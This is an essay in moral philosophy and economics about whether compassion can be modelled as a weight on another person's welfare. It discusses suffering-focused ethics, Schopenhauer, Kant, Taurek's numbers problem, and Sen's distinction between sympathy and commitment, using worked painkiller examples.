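William MacAskill challenges the idea that happiness has no such value. He asks whether the world isn't at least a little better for having happy children who grow up to live rewarding lives. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* replies that on some theories of well-being, untroubled contentment is already as good as intense pleasure. On those theories, a happy life can be good for what it does for others but not in itself, though few parents would describe their children's happiness that way.

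The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes the view of some writers that only the most extreme suffering should rank highest. These writers don't have to claim that preventing a stubbed toe matters more than a lifetime of joy. But they have to say where extreme suffering begins, and pain just above that line will count for vastly more than pain just below it.

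Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that principles many people find plausible lead to a similar conclusion, that no number of happy people could make up for enough terrible suffering. One principle is, roughly, that enough people in terrible suffering would be worse than any number of people whose lives were only slightly bad. Another is that adding any number of happy people makes the world worse if enough people with bad lives, even slightly bad ones, are added with them. By the first principle, replacing those slightly bad lives with enough terrible ones would make the world worse still, however many happy people were added. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of these two principles or one of the argument's more technical assumptions.

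Nearly every life contains some suffering. If suffering ranks strictly above happiness, so that no happiness can make up for it, a painless end to all life would seem to be an improvement. Vinding replies that other things may matter too. Mayerfeld, for instance, thinks death is bad because people need to stay alive to complete their projects, and because respecting their autonomy means not thwarting their wish to live. Vinding adds that people have to exist to relieve anyone's suffering. He also argues that the opposing view has a worse implication, because if happiness can make up for suffering, it could be right to kill everyone in agonising ways and replace them with enough very happy beings.

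That comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who only adds up happiness and suffering, but the original problem remains. Appealing to projects and autonomy helps only if they can sometimes outweigh suffering, which those who put suffering above everything else must deny. On their view, the living would also have no practical reason to carry on if ending all life prevented more suffering than they could ever relieve. Giving suffering a large but limited weight avoids the problem more simply. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a life with 2 units of suffering and 50 of happiness is still good on the whole. But with any limited weight, enough small pleasures for other people would again justify leaving someone in agony.

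## Compassion as a response to a person, not a quantity

A sympathy coefficient, an equal weight and extra weight for suffering are all ways for Anna to weigh Ben's relief against other gains. Some philosophers think no weight, however large, describes compassion correctly, because compassion is a response to Ben, not an estimate of how much he matters.

Suppose the dose would do 6 units of good for either Ben or Cara, and Anna gives it to Cara. If Anna weighs them equally, the total is as high as it could have been, and Cara's gain fully makes up for Ben's loss. The total gives Anna a reason to look for a second dose, which would add another 6, but no reason to regret how she used the first. Ben is still in pain, though, and if Anna feels compassion for him, she will be sorry that she could not help him and may tell him so.

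A weight also implies that a large enough gain to Anna would outweigh Ben's pain. With a λ of 0.8, she will leave him in pain for any gain to herself of more than 4.8. Few people would blame her for having a limit, but a woman who sits up all night with a sick friend compares his good with other things only when she has to choose between them. She finds the choice hard because she already cares about him.

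A defender of weights can fairly answer, as Edgeworth did, that the coefficient λ describes what Anna would choose on reflection, not what goes through her mind. But two women with the same λ for Ben will make the same choices, even if one loves him and the other has merely resolved to be 80% as generous to him as to herself. To tell them apart, we need an account of their motives, which λ doesn't provide.

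### Schopenhauer on suffering with another

Arthur Schopenhauer made compassion the foundation of ethics. He entered his essay *On the Basis of Morality* for a Royal Danish Society prize. The society rejected the essay in 1840 even though, according to Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer's Compassionate Morality*, it was the only entry.

Schopenhauer argued by elimination. Every action has a motive, and every motive concerns somebody's well-being or suffering. If Anna acts for her own well-being, which includes acting from hope of heaven, fear of disgrace or the wish to think well of herself, her act is egoistic and has no moral worth. If she acts to make someone else suffer, her motive is malice. An act therefore has moral worth only if another person's good moves her directly, as her own good usually does, and he called this motive compassion. If Anna gives Ben the dose partly in the hope of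 a favour, her act has less moral worth, and if she does it only for the favour, it has none.

Schopenhauer thought compassion had two degrees. The lower degree stops Anna from hurting Ben for her own ends, and Schopenhauer took it to be the source of justice. The higher degree moves her to help Ben. She does not have to feel compassion every time, because she can adopt a general rule of harming no one.

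It is hard to see how Ben's pain could move Anna directly, since she does not feel it. In *Pain, Pity, and Motivation*, Nilsson explains why Schopenhauer needed this claim by comparing him with Spinoza and Hume. All three thought that pain and pleasure drive nearly everything people do. For Spinoza, pity is a sadness we catch from someone else, and we help that person by trying to remove its cause, in order to free ourselves from the sadness. Hume avoided this selfish result by describing pity as a desire for the other person's happiness, but he could not explain why the pain Anna feels on seeing Ben should make her want to end his pain instead of her own.

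Schopenhauer's solution was that Ben's own pain moves Anna to act. Nilsson suggests that Schopenhauer assumed every act aims to remove the suffering that causes it. On that assumption, if Anna's own distress made her act, she would be trying to end that distress.

Schopenhauer criticised an earlier writer, Cassina, for treating compassion as a brief illusion in which we imagine that the sufferer's pain is ours. In his view, Anna knows all along that Ben is the one in pain, and she feels the pain as Ben's. Schopenhauer called this the great mystery of ethics and thought that only metaphysics could explain it. He believed that everything is at bottom a single will, and that people only appear to be separate.

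Nilsson objects that, as far as we know, nobody can feel another person's pain in this literal sense. The metaphysics also makes it unclear how compassion differs from egoism, because if Anna and Ben are really one, she relieves her own pain when she relieves his.

The puzzle mostly disappears if we drop the assumption about motives. Anna's distress can cause her to act without being the thing she is trying to end. Suppose someone offers her a pill that would remove her distress but leave Ben in agony. If she only wants to feel better, she will take it and leave. If she cares about Ben, the pill does not give her what she wants, which is his relief. She can want that without feeling his pain.

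This keeps Schopenhauer's central idea, that someone else's suffering can directly motivate a person to act, but does not support his claim that no other motive has moral worth. He held that another person's happiness, as such, leaves us indifferent. On his view, buying a cheerful friend a concert ticket simply because she would enjoy it would have no moral worth, though most people would consider it kind.

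### Compassion as a judgement

Martha Nussbaum offers an account that does not depend on sharing the sufferer's pain. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she argues that compassion rests on thoughts about what matters, so we can ask whether those thoughts are true. Her analysis starts from Aristotle, who described pity as involving three beliefs:

- The other person is suffering something serious.
- The person does not deserve it.
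- The same kind of thing could happen to oneself.

In *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, Sverdlik (1999) tests these conditions with examples. The first condition depends on what the observer considers serious. A kind parent is not as upset as a child crying hysterically over a broken toy, and nobody pities a dictator who is distraught because his lackeys have not grovelled enough. We may also feel sympathy for a relative whose dementia has left her perfectly content. Compassion therefore does not always follow the sufferer's own view of his interests, although following that view is one of the things people mean by giving those interests full weight.

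The second condition fits many cases, since people usually feel less compassion for someone who brought his troubles on himself. But Sverdlik points out that a prisoner's wife may accept that he deserves his sentence and still feel compassion for him.

The third condition has the least support. Rousseau thought kings had no pity for their subjects because they never expected to share their condition. In Thucydides' account of the plague at Athens, however, the survivors knew they were immune, yet felt more compassion for the sick. Sverdlik adds that a man can feel compassion for a woman in childbirth. He concludes that we can feel compassion for any suffering we can understand, although people find it easier to understand what they have been through.

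Nussbaum later replaced the third condition. In her revised account, the compassionate person judges that the sufferer is an important part of her own scheme of goals, as someone whose good is an end for her. Thinking "that could be me" may help her reach this judgement, but it is not part of compassion itself.

The revision brings Nussbaum closer to the weighted sum than critics of weighting might like, because if Ben has a place among Anna's goals, we can ask how large it is, and seriousness also comes in degrees. The main difference is that a judgement can be wrong, as when a sister says that Ben's agony is trivial, whereas a λ of 0.1 only describes what she prefers. But the sister could admit that his agony is serious and undeserved and still give him no place among her goals. Nussbaum's account explains why she would then feel nothing for Ben, but it does not by itself show why he should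 be one of her goals.

The ancient Stoics thought compassion was always mistaken. As Nussbaum explains, they held that only a person's moral character really matters, and that misfortune cannot damage it. They thought that pitying someone for losing his health or his family overrates those things and insults his dignity. They also thought that the attachments that lead us to pity lead us to anger when someone harms what we value. The Stoic Seneca therefore tried to make the emperor Nero gentler by persuading him to care less about worldly things, including those whose loss moves people to pity.

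This argument depends on the claim that losing a child is a minor matter. Nussbaum notes that one can accept the Stoic belief in equal human worth without accepting that claim. Someone who thinks all people have the same dignity can also think that pain and bereavement are serious for each of them, and so feel compassion.

### Kant's practical love

Immanuel Kant accepted part of the Stoic position. In passages Nussbaum quotes, he said "softheartedness" should not occur among human beings and called pity an insulting kind of beneficence. He also complained that pity increases the suffering in the world, because two people suffer instead of one.

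Kant still thought we have a duty to help. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished love as a feeling, which nobody can produce on command, from "practical love", which means doing good to people and so can be a duty. He imagined a man who has always enjoyed helping others, until grief leaves him unable to feel anything for them. If the man makes himself help anyway, because it is his duty, Kant says his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. In Sen's terms this is commitment, because the man helps on grounds other than his own expected welfare.

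Schopenhauer and Kant thus give moral worth to opposite motives. Suppose Anna has nursed Ben for a month and is so tired that his groans no longer move her. A sense of duty will get her out of bed when compassion fails. But Ben might be sorry to learn that duty was the only reason she had ever come. Sverdlik compares arguments on both sides and tentatively concludes that neither motive is clearly better. Kant himself gave feeling a supporting role. He thought we should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons because the sympathy they arouse helps move us to act when duty alone might not.

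Kant's duty of beneficence does not set a weight either. It requires Anna to adopt other people's happiness as one of her ends and to let them decide, for the most part, what counts as their happiness, though she may refuse to supply something she thinks will harm them. It leaves her some freedom over whom to help and how much. She may sometimes keep a dose for herself, but she may not adopt a policy of never helping anyone.

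Kant also said that we must never treat people *merely* as means. Anna uses a baker as a means when she buys his bread, but he has agreed to the exchange and gets something from it. If she pays with money she knows is forged, she treats him merely as a means, because he could not agree to what she is really doing.

Kant's rule explains why Anna should not take Ben's own dose, worth 6 units to him, to split with Cara, even though the two of them would gain 4 each. A larger weight on Ben's interests would protect him only in some cases. If his loss counted one and a half times, it would come to 9 against their 8, and Anna would have to leave him the dose. But if the dose could give four people 3 units each, their gain of 12 would justify taking it. A weight high enough to rule out every such case would also forbid Anna to give a dose of her own to someone else whenever Ben wanted it. Kant's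 rule concerns how she gets the dose, so taking Ben's would be just as much a theft if he had only 1 unit to lose.

### Rawls on separate people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons because they take the way one person sensibly plans her life, accepting losses now for larger gains later, and apply it to a whole society. They do this by imagining a sympathetic spectator who experiences everyone's desires as if they were her own. She balances these desires as one person would balance her own, and so treats many people as one. If Rawls is right, the spectator's mistake is a kind of excessive sympathy, which has something in common with Schopenhauer's belief that we are all one will.

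Summing need not come from merging people in this way. Suppose a mother has three sick children. She can take one to a hospital in the north or the other two to a hospital in the south, and each will recover only if treated. She loves each child separately, so she has three wishes, one for each child, and she can fulfil either one or two of them. If she drives south, she has added up her reasons, and she did not need to imagine one person suffering all three illnesses. Harsanyi's theorem also yields a weighted sum without a spectator who merges people, because it relies on what is better for each person.

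Rawls's supporters can reply that the child in the north gets nothing from her siblings' recovery. That is true, so their gain does not *compensate* her. But the mother can still say that the reasons to go south *outweigh* the reasons to go north, even if the northern child's loss is complete. It would also be too strong to say that no one may ever bear a loss for another's sake, since rules that favour the worst off, including Rawls's own principles of justice, leave some people with less so that others can have more.

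### David and the five

John Taurek rejected even the mother's way of counting. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) describes his best-known case, in which six strangers will die without a certain drug. David needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think we should save the five. In *Should the numbers count?* (1977), Taurek denied that the numbers give us a reason to. He wrote that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. In the same way, nobody loses five lives when five people die. He said he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance.

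One of Taurek's arguments is that if David owned the drug, he could surely use it to save himself, and if he may do that, we may do it for him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission is agent-relative. David may save *himself* instead of five strangers, but it does not follow that anyone else may save him instead of them. If it did, then since a man may perhaps keep his own arm instead of saving a stranger's life, we would be free to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even if saving the life required no sacrifice from us.

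Parfit also defends sums of suffering against C. S. Lewis, who argued that they don't exist because when two people have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. Parfit asks why Lewis did not add that a sum must be felt at a single moment, which would make years of agony no worse than their worst instant. Someone might reasonably decide that having fifty minor headaches over her life would be worse than having one migraine, because she would suffer more in total, though never all at once. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty.

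This shows that the sum makes sense, but Taurek could accept that and still deny that the sum matters. The woman with fifty headaches lives through all of them, whereas none of the fifty people lives through more than one. The debate is therefore about what equal concern for each person requires. Parfit thinks it requires saving the five: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

*Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) sets out and criticises two arguments by the philosopher Frances Kamm for the same conclusion. The first concerns ties. If we can save either Al or Bob, their claims balance. Now suppose Cait is with Bob, so we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait. If we would still toss a coin, Cait's presence has made no difference, and we seem to have ignored her.

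Muñoz answers with a comparison to voting. Majority rule treats voters equally, because it makes no difference which people form the majority, but so does a unanimity rule, because everyone has the same veto. Taurek's view is like the unanimity rule, since no group, however large, can override one person with an equally strong claim. His view still takes Cait into account, because if we can save both her and Bob, we may not save only Bob and leave her to die for no reason. Kamm's argument needs the further principle that one extra person should break a tie. Muñoz finds this principle plausible but denies that it follows from equality.

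Kamm's second argument compares three outcomes without adding anyone's losses together:

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody.
2. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al.
3. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al.

Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second step. Two lives may be "on a par", meaning that neither is more valuable but they are valuable in different ways, so we cannot simply swap one for the other. Someone who cannot choose between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea may still be undecided after the seaside hotel adds a free breakfast. If the two holidays were exactly equal, the breakfast would settle the choice.

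That is a good account of why people are not interchangeable, but it does not make the coin toss much easier to accept. Saving Cait's life is a much larger improvement than a free breakfast. Muñoz notes that when two options are on a par, a third can still differ enough to be better than both. For instance, saving one person's life is better than saving either of two other people's fingers. Taurek must say that extra lives never make a large enough difference. In *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, Sanders (1988) imagines a choice between saving a planet with ten billion inhabitants and a capsule with one, and by Taurek's reasoning we should again toss a coin.

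Sanders agrees with Taurek that losses *to* different people do not sum, but he thinks the numbers are relevant because there is also the loss *of* each person. Taurek refused to consider this second kind of loss because he thought doing so meant treating people as objects. That seems too strict. When a woman dies, her friends grieve both for what she has lost and because she is gone, and nobody would say that the second kind of grief treats her as an object. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) argues more simply that even if five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone, five people are suffering a loss, and it is hard to see why the other four should count for nothing.

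Muñoz suspects that no argument from premises both sides accept will settle whether numbers count, although he finds Taurek's view almost incredible. Equality alone may not refute Taurek, but nothing in compassion supports him. A rescuer who cares about all six people wants each of them to live, but she can save only the five or the one. To toss a coin, she would have to think that after the first person in the larger group, the other four gave her no further reason to save that group.

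### When one person's claim loses

The case against summing is stronger when the harms are unequal. One can save five lives instead of one and still refuse to leave a person in agony so that a million others can avoid a headache. Parfit allows for this. He suggests that the urgency of a person's claim may not always match how bad the outcome would be, so we might put the agony first even if the headaches were worse in total. But he doubts that we should always do so. Suppose that yesterday many people were each in agony and one other man had only a minor pain. Today we can spare him a day of agony or spare each of them a day of minor pain. If we help them, he will have had one day of each, just as each of them would if we helped him. It is then less clear that his claim should come first, however many of them there are.

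The replies to Taurek do not refute Kant's rule either. When the rescuer gives the drug to the five, David dies because there was not enough for him, and his death does not help the others. If David were healthy and the five needed his organs, the numbers would be the same, but most people who would give the five the drug would not kill David for them. Someone who accepts that five deaths are worse than one can consistently refuse to kill him, because she objects to using David in this way, whatever the total.

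Counting also doesn't settle how the rescuer should treat David once she has decided. Parfit calls it David's misfortune, and in a way unfair, that the others' claims outweigh his, though he thinks a coin toss would only move the bad luck to someone else. A compassionate rescuer will not treat David's claim as cancelled. She might explain her choice to him and stay with him if she can. A defender of weights can agree, since a formula for choosing between people need not describe everything we owe to the one who loses. But he must then accept that Anna could have the right λ for everyone and still lack compassion.

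## Whether helping another is still maximising one's own utility

"Utility" can mean what a person's choices promote or how well her own life goes. With a λ of 0.8, Anna maximises her total utility in the first sense by giving Ben the dose. A sceptic could say that she has therefore served herself, because she wanted Ben to have the dose and got what she wanted, but this confuses the two meanings. The same reasoning would make a mother who dies for her child an egoist.

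### From a description to a motive

The sceptic's argument has five steps:

1. Whatever Anna chooses, after thinking about it, is what she prefers.
2. Her utility function gives higher numbers to the options she prefers.
3. So she always maximises her own utility.
4. Her own utility is her own good.
5. So she always acts for her own good.

Steps 1 to 3 are true by definition of anyone whose choices are consistent. Step 4 switches to welfare and is false of Anna, whose welfare falls when she gives the dose away. Even if giving had made her better off, step 5 would not follow, because people sometimes benefit from things they do for other reasons.

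Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called this way of thinking "definitional egoism" and traced its modern form to revealed preference theory. On that theory, a person who chooses *x* when she could have had *y* reveals a preference for *x*, and her utility is just a number that represents such preferences. An egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant therefore all appear to maximise their own utility if their choices are consistent. Sen thought the approach assumed that we can learn what people prefer only by watching them choose.

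The theory has some content, because it rules out inconsistent choices, but inconsistency is hard to prove. If Anna gives Ben a dose on Monday and keeps one on Tuesday, she may have contradicted herself, changed her mind, or decided it was her turn. Sen expected a poll of economists to find some who thought the theory could not be refuted, some who thought it could be but had not been, and some who thought it obviously false.

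Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, attacked this kind of egoism in sermons he published in 1726. He would have said that all of Anna's desires are her own, but that it does not follow that they are all desires *for* her own good. She may be pleased when Ben finally falls asleep, but only because she already cared about him. She may still have helped him only to get that pleasure, but that is a claim about her motives, and it needs evidence that a definition of utility cannot provide. Psychologists have tried to test such claims by experiment.

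The sceptic has a better argument if welfare means getting what one prefers. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, a paper on Sen's work, reports that this is the received view of consumer welfare in economics, and that economists therefore often use "utility" for both a ranking of preferences and a person's welfare. On this view, Anna does benefit by giving the dose away. But so does a soldier who knowingly throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, and self-sacrifice becomes impossible except by mistake. A more plausible version counts only preferences about the person's own life. Anna's wish to be free of pain would then count towards her welfare, but her wish for Ben to be free of pain would not.

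Confusing the two meanings of utility can also distort public decisions. Suppose a town asks residents how much they would pay for a free clinic and treats each answer as the benefit to that resident. Anna is healthy and expects never to use the clinic, but she would pay 10 because she thinks sick people should have a doctor. The town would be wrong to record this as a gain of 10 in her own welfare.

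### Sympathy and commitment

Sen wanted to show that people do not always choose what they expect to be best for themselves. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes a passage in which he imagines someone who learns that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick, she feels *sympathy*, by which Sen means that her own welfare depends on theirs. If it leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is *commitment*.

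Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because it can serve the agent's own welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, separates the feeling from the action. A woman who is miserable because her friend is ill will cheer up when he recovers, even if a doctor she has never met cured him. In that case, her sympathy is only a feeling and involves no motive. Her action is based on sympathy only if she helps in order to feel better and would not have helped otherwise. Sen noted that a person can feel sympathy and still help for some other reason.

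Sen's other example concerns two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second promptly takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. Asked which he would have taken, he says the small one, and his friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen thought that if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he should have been content. His anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of commitment to a rule of good manners.

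Geoffrey Brennan, whose objections Peacock discusses, doubted that the example shows commitment. The boy's anger has at least one selfish explanation. He may have taken the small apple hoping to be admired, and been angry because he wasn't. To rule that out, we would have to know whether he would have made the same choice if nobody had been watching.

### Two people who give Ben the dose

Anna's flatmate, Dora, also has one dose, worth 4 to her. Dora puts no weight on Ben's welfare as such, but she hears his groans through the wall, and the misery lowers her own welfare by 5. The drug would stop the groans. She gives Ben the dose because keeping it would leave her with 4 − 5 = −1, while giving it away leaves her with 0. The groans don't disturb Anna, but she would give him her dose because his gain of 6, weighted by 0.8, is more than the 4 she would give up.

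Now suppose a friend invites whichever of them has the dose to stay across town for the night. She cannot hear Ben from there, and Dora knows she will soon forget about him.

| Choice | Value at home | Value when going out |
|---|---|---|
| Dora keeps the dose | −1 | 4 |
| Dora gives it to Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Anna keeps the dose | 4 | 4 |
| Anna gives it to Ben | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Dora puts the dose in her bag and leaves. Anna gives hers to Ben on her way out.

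An economist who had only watched them at home could have missed this difference. If he varied how much the dose was worth to each woman, he would find that Anna gave it up when that value was below 4.8, and Dora when it was below 5. Since Ben gains 6, he would estimate λ at 0.8 for Anna and about 0.83 for Dora, and conclude that Dora was slightly more compassionate.

By Sen's test, a choice shows commitment if the person would have made it even if she had expected another option to be better for her. Anna's choice passes, and it would still pass if Ben promised her a large reward, as long as she would have given him the dose without it. A committed choice can therefore also be the best one for the person who makes it.

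Peacock uses such cases to argue that sympathy and commitment differ in the agent's reason for acting, not in how she expects to fare. Sen originally defined commitment as choosing an act that one believes will be worse for oneself than an available alternative. Suppose Dora knows she would be better off going out, but gives Ben the dose because it is the nearest way to get some quiet. Her act is commitment by Sen's original definition but not by Peacock's criterion, because she acts for her own comfort.

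Peacock describes a committed person's reason as one she would act on whatever the consequences for her own welfare. Taken literally, this is too strict. Anna would keep the dose if it were worth 5 to her, and almost everyone stops helping once it would harm their own welfare enough. A more reasonable claim is that Anna's welfare limits what she will do for Ben but is not her reason for helping him.

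Peacock also says the reason must be moral, in a broad sense that includes loyalty to a class or community. This fits Kant's grieving man, who helps people only from duty, better than it fits compassion, because Anna may want Ben's pain to stop without consulting any principle. Peacock would still place her with the committed, since Ben's welfare matters to her separately from her own, though "commitment" is an odd name for what moves a mother to pick up a crying baby.

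### What counts as a preference

Sen said that commitment involves choosing against one's preferences. He used "preference" in what he considered its usual sense, in which a person prefers the option she believes will leave her better off. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that economists do not usually mean this. He recommends using the word for an *all-things-considered ranking*, which covers everything that matters to the person, including her comfort, her promises and Ben's pain. In that sense, Anna prefers to give the dose away, and her commitment is one of the reasons for her preference rather than something opposed to it.

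Hausman also thinks preference should not be defined as choice. Someone can prefer peace to war in the twenty-third century, though nothing she does will reveal it. In the harvest game, Anna would rather she and Ben both help than be the only one who helps, but she never chooses between those two outcomes, because Ben decides whether he helps.

Hausman's proposal does not help the sceptic. If a ranking can include anything that matters to Anna, we cannot infer from her following it whether she is better off. He and Sen therefore agree about what she does when she gives the dose away, and disagree mainly about what to call it.

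Sen had another reason for not wanting a single ranking. He described a person who uses one ordering to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do and his actual choices. Such a person may be consistent, Sen wrote, but he is "close to being a social moron". Harsanyi had separated people's ethical preferences from their personal ones, but that distinction does not show which to follow when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. A man who likes lamb best may wish he preferred vegetables, and may order the vegetables for that reason. Dora may likewise wish she were someone who would leave the dose for Ben on her way out. A ranking of her options for the evening would not include that wish, which may be the best sign that she will change.

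Hausman can allow for all of this by describing separately what goes into a person's final ranking. Sen wants to keep several senses of "preference" as tools, whereas Hausman expects people to confuse them. The history of the sceptic's argument suggests that Hausman is right about the risk of confusion.

### Acting on someone else's goal

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen divided the standard picture of self-interest into three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold. *Self-centred welfare* means a person's welfare does not depend on how other people fare. *Self-welfare goal* means her only goal is her own welfare. *Self-goal choice* means she chooses entirely in pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

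| Assumption | Dora | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | false | true |
| Self-welfare goal | true | false |
| Self-goal choice | true | true |

A sympathy coefficient can therefore represent two different departures from self-interest. If it measures how much Ben's pain hurts the agent, as in Dora's case, she departs only from self-centred welfare. If it measures how much she cares about his pain apart from its effect on her, she departs from self-welfare goal. In both cases she still satisfies self-goal choice, because the weighted sum is her own objective, even if Ben's welfare makes up most of it.

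In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen wrote that people can also depart from self-goal choice by following rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. He later gave the example of an airline passenger whose neighbour asks her to lower the window shade so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is a silly waste of time and would rather have the sun, but she lowers the shade. On Sen's account, she lets the man pursue his goal without adopting it as her own.

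He said something similar about games like the harvest. Suppose Anna and Ben each care only about their own payoffs, but both act *as if* exploiting a helpful neighbour were worth 2 to them instead of 5. If each expects the other to help, both help, and they get 3 apiece instead of 1. They do better by their real preferences because they do not act on them directly. Peacock points out that Sen describes this behaviour in much the same terms as departures from self-goal choice. Anna would still do better by her real goal if she stayed at home while Ben helped her, so anyone who thinks she must always act on that goal will call her irrational, as critics said of Gauthier's constrained maximiser.

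The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that commitments can change a person's goals. Anna may come to want Ben's relief for its own sake, and act on that. But he doubts that anyone can act intentionally while pursuing no goal of her own. When the passenger reaches for the shade, she is trying to do something, perhaps to oblige her neighbour, and that is now her goal. If she had no goal, it would be hard to see moving her arm as something she chose to do.

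The passenger does not share the man's goal, however. If she wanted him to enjoy his game, she would look for other ways to help, such as lending him her headphones. She only avoids getting in his way. Pettit can say that her goal is to be a considerate neighbour. But if every reason a person acts on counts as one of her goals, self-goal choice is true by definition, and we learn no more about her from it than from the claim that she always maximises her own utility.

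The distinction matters for compassion when someone disagrees with their helper about what is good for them. On the night that Ben's daughter is visiting, Anna wants him out of pain and thinks he would be better off taking the dose. If she were simply pursuing her goal of relieving his pain, she would have a strong reason to dissolve it in his tea. She leaves the tea alone because the decision is his. Pettit would say that respecting Ben's decision is another of her goals, while Sen would say that it limits how she may pursue her goals.

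### Turning a rule into a ranking

Some philosophers think that a ranking of outcomes can include even this sort of respect. They take a moral view that does not appear to maximise anything, work out what it requires in each case, and then rank outcomes so that the highest available option is always the one the view permits. This is called *consequentialising*, because it gives the view the form of consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome.

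Suppose a rule forbids Anna ever to take another person's medicine without consent. We could try to match the rule by ranking every outcome with such a theft below every outcome without one. This fails if she learns that stealing Ben's dose would prevent two strangers from each stealing somebody else's. One theft is better than two, so stealing now ranks higher, but the rule still forbids it. To match the rule, we have to rank thefts *by Anna* below any number of thefts by other people. Everyone else needs a separate ranking that puts their own thefts last. If Anna could steal once today to stop herself stealing twice next week, her ranking also has to put thefts she commits *now* at the bottom.

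Good manners require similar adjustments. A boy who never takes the largest apple will take the small one when offered a small and a medium apple, but the medium one if someone adds a large apple. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. We can fit them by ranking "the medium apple when a larger one is left" above the small apple, and "the medium apple when it is the largest" below it. With enough detail, a ranking can reproduce a great many moral views, but not all of them. Suppose Anna has foolishly promised the same dose to both Ben and Cara. Some people think she will do wrong whatever she does, but a ranking of her options always puts at least one of them at the top, and so permits it.

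Even where the method succeeds, the ranking may not explain the behaviour it fits. We can accurately describe a chess player as ranking every illegal move below every legal one, and predict from this that she will never move a rook diagonally. But she avoids that move because the rules forbid it, and it ranks low for the same reason. Likewise, Anna leaves Ben's medicine alone because it is his, and we put her thefts at the bottom of the ranking only after finding out that she would refuse to steal.

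Defenders of consequentialising can point to cases where people do seem to act because of how they rank outcomes. A father who works two jobs so that his daughter can study wants her to flourish more than he wants other children to, and promoting that outcome is probably his reason. Consequentialising is a good way of comparing moral views, since it shows exactly which outcomes each must treat differently, but whether the ranking is also someone's reason for acting depends on the person.

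Sufficiently detailed rankings would distinguish Anna from Dora, as a defender could add, because Anna's would include whether Ben is in pain and Dora's would include whether she can hear him. But the economist who watched them at home did not know that he needed to separate the two, and he would have had to guess at their reasons before he knew which choices to look for. Sen concluded that observing choices is not enough to show how common commitment is, and that we also need introspection and discussion. Ben could ask Dora why she gave him the dose, though she might falsely say that it was because he was in pain.

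## Comparing one person's experience with another's

Even if the economist who watched Anna and Dora learns that Anna helps Ben for his own sake, he still cannot say how much weight she gives Ben's welfare. Her λ multiplies Ben's welfare, so its size depends on the unit we use to measure that welfare, and we cannot derive from Ben's choices a unit that also applies to Anna's welfare.

### The scaling problem

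As the painkiller example showed, rescaling Ben's utilities changes none of his choices but can change what Anna should do, even under an equal-weight rule. Doubling his gain from 6 to 12 halves the λ above which she gives him the dose, from 2/3 to 1/3. A λ of 0.8 therefore has no definite meaning unless their utilities are measured in a common unit.

Some rules also require comparing how well off people are to begin with. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities doesn't change which option a weighted sum favors, because the dose still raises his utility by 6. It can matter if we give priority to the worse off by adding the square roots of people's utilities. Raising Ben from 1 to 7 then adds 1.65 to the sum, while raising him from 101 to 107 adds only 0.29.

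### Just-perceivable increments

Edgeworth proposed a natural unit of pleasure, the smallest increase that a person can notice. He counted each unit equally, whoever feels it, and multiplied the number of units by how long the pleasure lasts and how many people feel it. On this scale, two hours of a three-unit pleasure for one person equals two hours of a one-unit pleasure for each of three people.

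Edgeworth called the equality of just-noticeable increments of pleasure "a first principle incapable of proof", but he offered some support for it within one life. If a person preferred one increment to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure, and so would be at least two noticeable steps rather than one. This reasoning does not extend to two people, because nobody can feel both Anna's increment and Ben's and prefer one. Suppose Anna can distinguish forty steps between comfort and her worst pain, and Ben only ten. By Edgeworth's method, her worst pain is four times as bad as his. She may feel pain more intensely, or she may only be better at telling her pains apart, as a trained taster can distinguish more wines than a beginner without enjoying them more.

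Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would record the intensity of someone's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the curve would measure their happiness. Without one, he relied on outward signs, using the psychologist Alexander Bain's principle that the same signs indicate the same feelings, with allowances for how demonstrative people are. He also noted that people are unsure about their own pleasures, and thought that errors in judging other people's would average out over many observations. Random errors do average out, but if observers generally underrate the pain of people who don't complain, more observations will not correct that error.

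Edgeworth believed that people differ in their capacity for pleasure, and that those with more of it should receive more means because they would get more pleasure from them. He thought this capacity generally rises with a being's place "in the scale of evolution". In a famine, he expected even people with unequal capacities to get equal shares, since refined pleasures could not make up for extreme privation. He acknowledged that some of his applications assumed differences that had not been established. Comfortable people can easily suppose that they have finer feelings than the poor.

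### The same range for everyone

Relative utilitarianism rules out such claims by giving everyone the same range. Each person's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Gambles fix the points in between, as they did for the traveller who ranked Bangkok between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The option with the highest sum of utilities is best.

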